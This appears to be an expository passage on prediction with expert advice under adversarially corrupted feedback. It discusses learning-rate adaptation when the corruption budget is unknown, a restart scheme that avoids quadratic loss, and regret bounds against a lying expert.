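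Choosing this rate, however, requires knowing C. If η is too high, the C² term dominates, and if it is too low, the learner discounts bad experts too slowly and the (ln K)/η term dominates.

C is often unknown in applications. Papagiannis and colleagues consider a classifier that learns from labels, each wrong with probability at most γ < 1/2. They turn this into a problem with corrupted experts whose budget C depends on γ, so a learner that doesn't know γ doesn't know C either. They leave open whether such a learner must incur a loss of order C², and whether adapting the learning rate to the reported losses would help.

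### Why gradual adaptation can fail

Sima and colleagues prove that starting with a high rate and lowering it as the reported losses grow can fail. For every β between 1 and 3/2, and every rule that sets the rate from past reported losses, some true and reported losses make the learner lose at least a constant times C^β.

The adversary can do this only for some combinations of C and K. The theorem guarantees that there is a suitable C of at least K^((3−2β)/β)/(log K)^(2/β), and in the proof C is also at most about 2K. For β = 4/3, C therefore lies between K^(1/4) and about 2K, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the lower bound. Over such a range, C^β grows faster than C log K.

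In the proof, the adversary opens with K rounds in which it reports expert 1 as wrong from round 1 on, expert 2 from round 2 on, and so forth. The learner then has two options, and the adversary has an answer to each:

- If the learner uses low rates, it keeps too much weight on experts with reported errors, and its reported loss soon exceeds C^β. The adversary makes those errors real, except for the ones it reported for the best expert, which was in fact always right.
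- If the learner uses high rates, large gaps open between the experts' weights. About K^(β−1) of the experts form a ladder in which each has at least K times the weight of the next. The adversary lets the top expert err unseen for K rounds, which costs the learner at least K/2. It then reports that expert's further errors honestly and moves down to the next one. The whole ladder costs about K^β/2.

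Lowering the rate after the opening doesn't help in the second case, because the proof assumes the step rule, so the gaps in the ladder remain.

Sima and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on all adaptive rates, but the proof doesn't cover the total-loss rule. Under that rule, a lower rate brings the rungs of the ladder closer together.

### Guess, double and restart

Sima and colleagues instead use a restart scheme. The learner first guesses that C is 1 and uses a rate of 1 divided by its guess. It keeps a running total of each expert's reported losses. When the smallest total reaches twice the guess, the learner takes that total as its new guess, lowers the rate to match, and resets all the weights to 1.

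The perfect expert's reported total never exceeds C, so neither does the guess. If C is 1,000 and all losses are 0 or 1, the guesses are 1, 2, 4, and so on up to at most 512, with no more than nine restarts. The fixed-rate bound limits the loss between restarts to order C log K, so the total is at most of order C log C log K. This settles the open question by showing that a learner can avoid a loss of order C² without knowing C. Sima and colleagues suspect that the extra factor log C comes from their proof rather than the scheme.

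Restarting works because it removes weight differences that the learner created while its rate was too high. Suppose an expert has ten reported errors at rate 1, which reduces its weight to 0.00005, and the learner later lowers its rate to 0.001. Under the step rule, a rival with no reported errors would need 10,000 of them before the two weights were equal. A restart makes them equal immediately. It also erases what the learner had correctly learned about bad experts, so the learner may make more mistakes relearning this after each restart.

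The learner has to undo its early penalties, but it can do so without restarting. The total-loss rule applies each new rate to all past reported losses, so the ten errors would reduce the expert's weight only to 0.99 at the new rate. If the learner changes its rate at the same moments as the restart scheme, its loss under this rule is also at most order C log C log K. This result is not in the paper, but the paper's proof needs only small changes to show it. Between rate changes, the smallest reported total stays at about twice the guess or less, so the best expert's weight never falls far below e^(−2), and the same limit on the peak shares applies.

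Sima and colleagues also simulated their attack for β = 4/3, with 16 to 4,096 experts and 20,000 rounds. Doubling C multiplied the loss by about 2.1 for a learner given C, by 2.0 for the restart scheme, and by 2.7 for a learner that lowered its rate gradually. They designed the attack to defeat gradual adaptation, so these results are weak evidence of how the learners would rank under other attacks.

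The analysis also covers the case where even the best expert makes mistakes. If that expert's true loss is L*, a fixed learning rate chosen with knowledge of C and L* keeps the regret to order √(C(C + L*) ln K) + C ln K. When L* is large, the usual bound with honest feedback is of order √(L* ln K), so a per-expert budget of C multiplies it by about √C.

### What carries over to a lying expert

When the feedback is uncorrupted, C is zero, and the lower bounds of order C log K and C² no longer apply. In the 100-expert example, uncorrupted feedback would have limited the learner's loss to about 7.3, even if all 99 experts other than the perfect one had been malicious. The adversary in that example caused a loss of 1,270 because it could damage the perfect expert's record and hide the other experts' errors. A malicious expert can do neither, since it controls only its own predictions.

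The restart scheme isn't needed against a lying expert either, because the total-loss rule with falling rates already defends adequately. But the step rule has the same weakness against a lying expert as it does against corrupted feedback. The truth-then-lie attack and the attacks on corrupted feedback both create a large difference in weights while the rate is high and exploit it once the rate has fallen.

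Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, makes the relation between the two kinds of model more precise. Ito uses random losses and a single budget, as Amir and colleagues do, but distinguishes two cases. If the adversary corrupts only what the learner observes, the true losses are the right measure, and the best possible bound is of order (ln K)/Δ + C. If it corrupts the experts' predictions themselves, the learner really suffers the corrupted losses. Ito proves that, under the total-loss rule with falling rates, the regret is then at most of order

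(ln K)/Δ + √(C (ln K)/Δ),

and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

A lying expert with honest feedback belongs to the second case. The bound applies to the two-expert game if we treat always lying as the malicious expert's normal behaviour. The gap Δ between the two experts' average losses is then μ, and each truth the malicious expert tells counts as one unit of corruption. Under the total-loss rule with falling rates, a malicious expert that tells C truths can therefore cause an excess loss of at most a constant plus a multiple of √C. With a fixed penalty factor, the excess loss can grow in proportion to C.

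Ito's bound doesn't improve on the earlier limits in games of ordinary length, because its constants are too large. For 5,000 truths at μ = 0.5, it is about 1,000, while the limit for any attack over 10,000 rounds is 59. But Ito's bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it shows that an attacker must keep telling the truth to keep adding to the damage.
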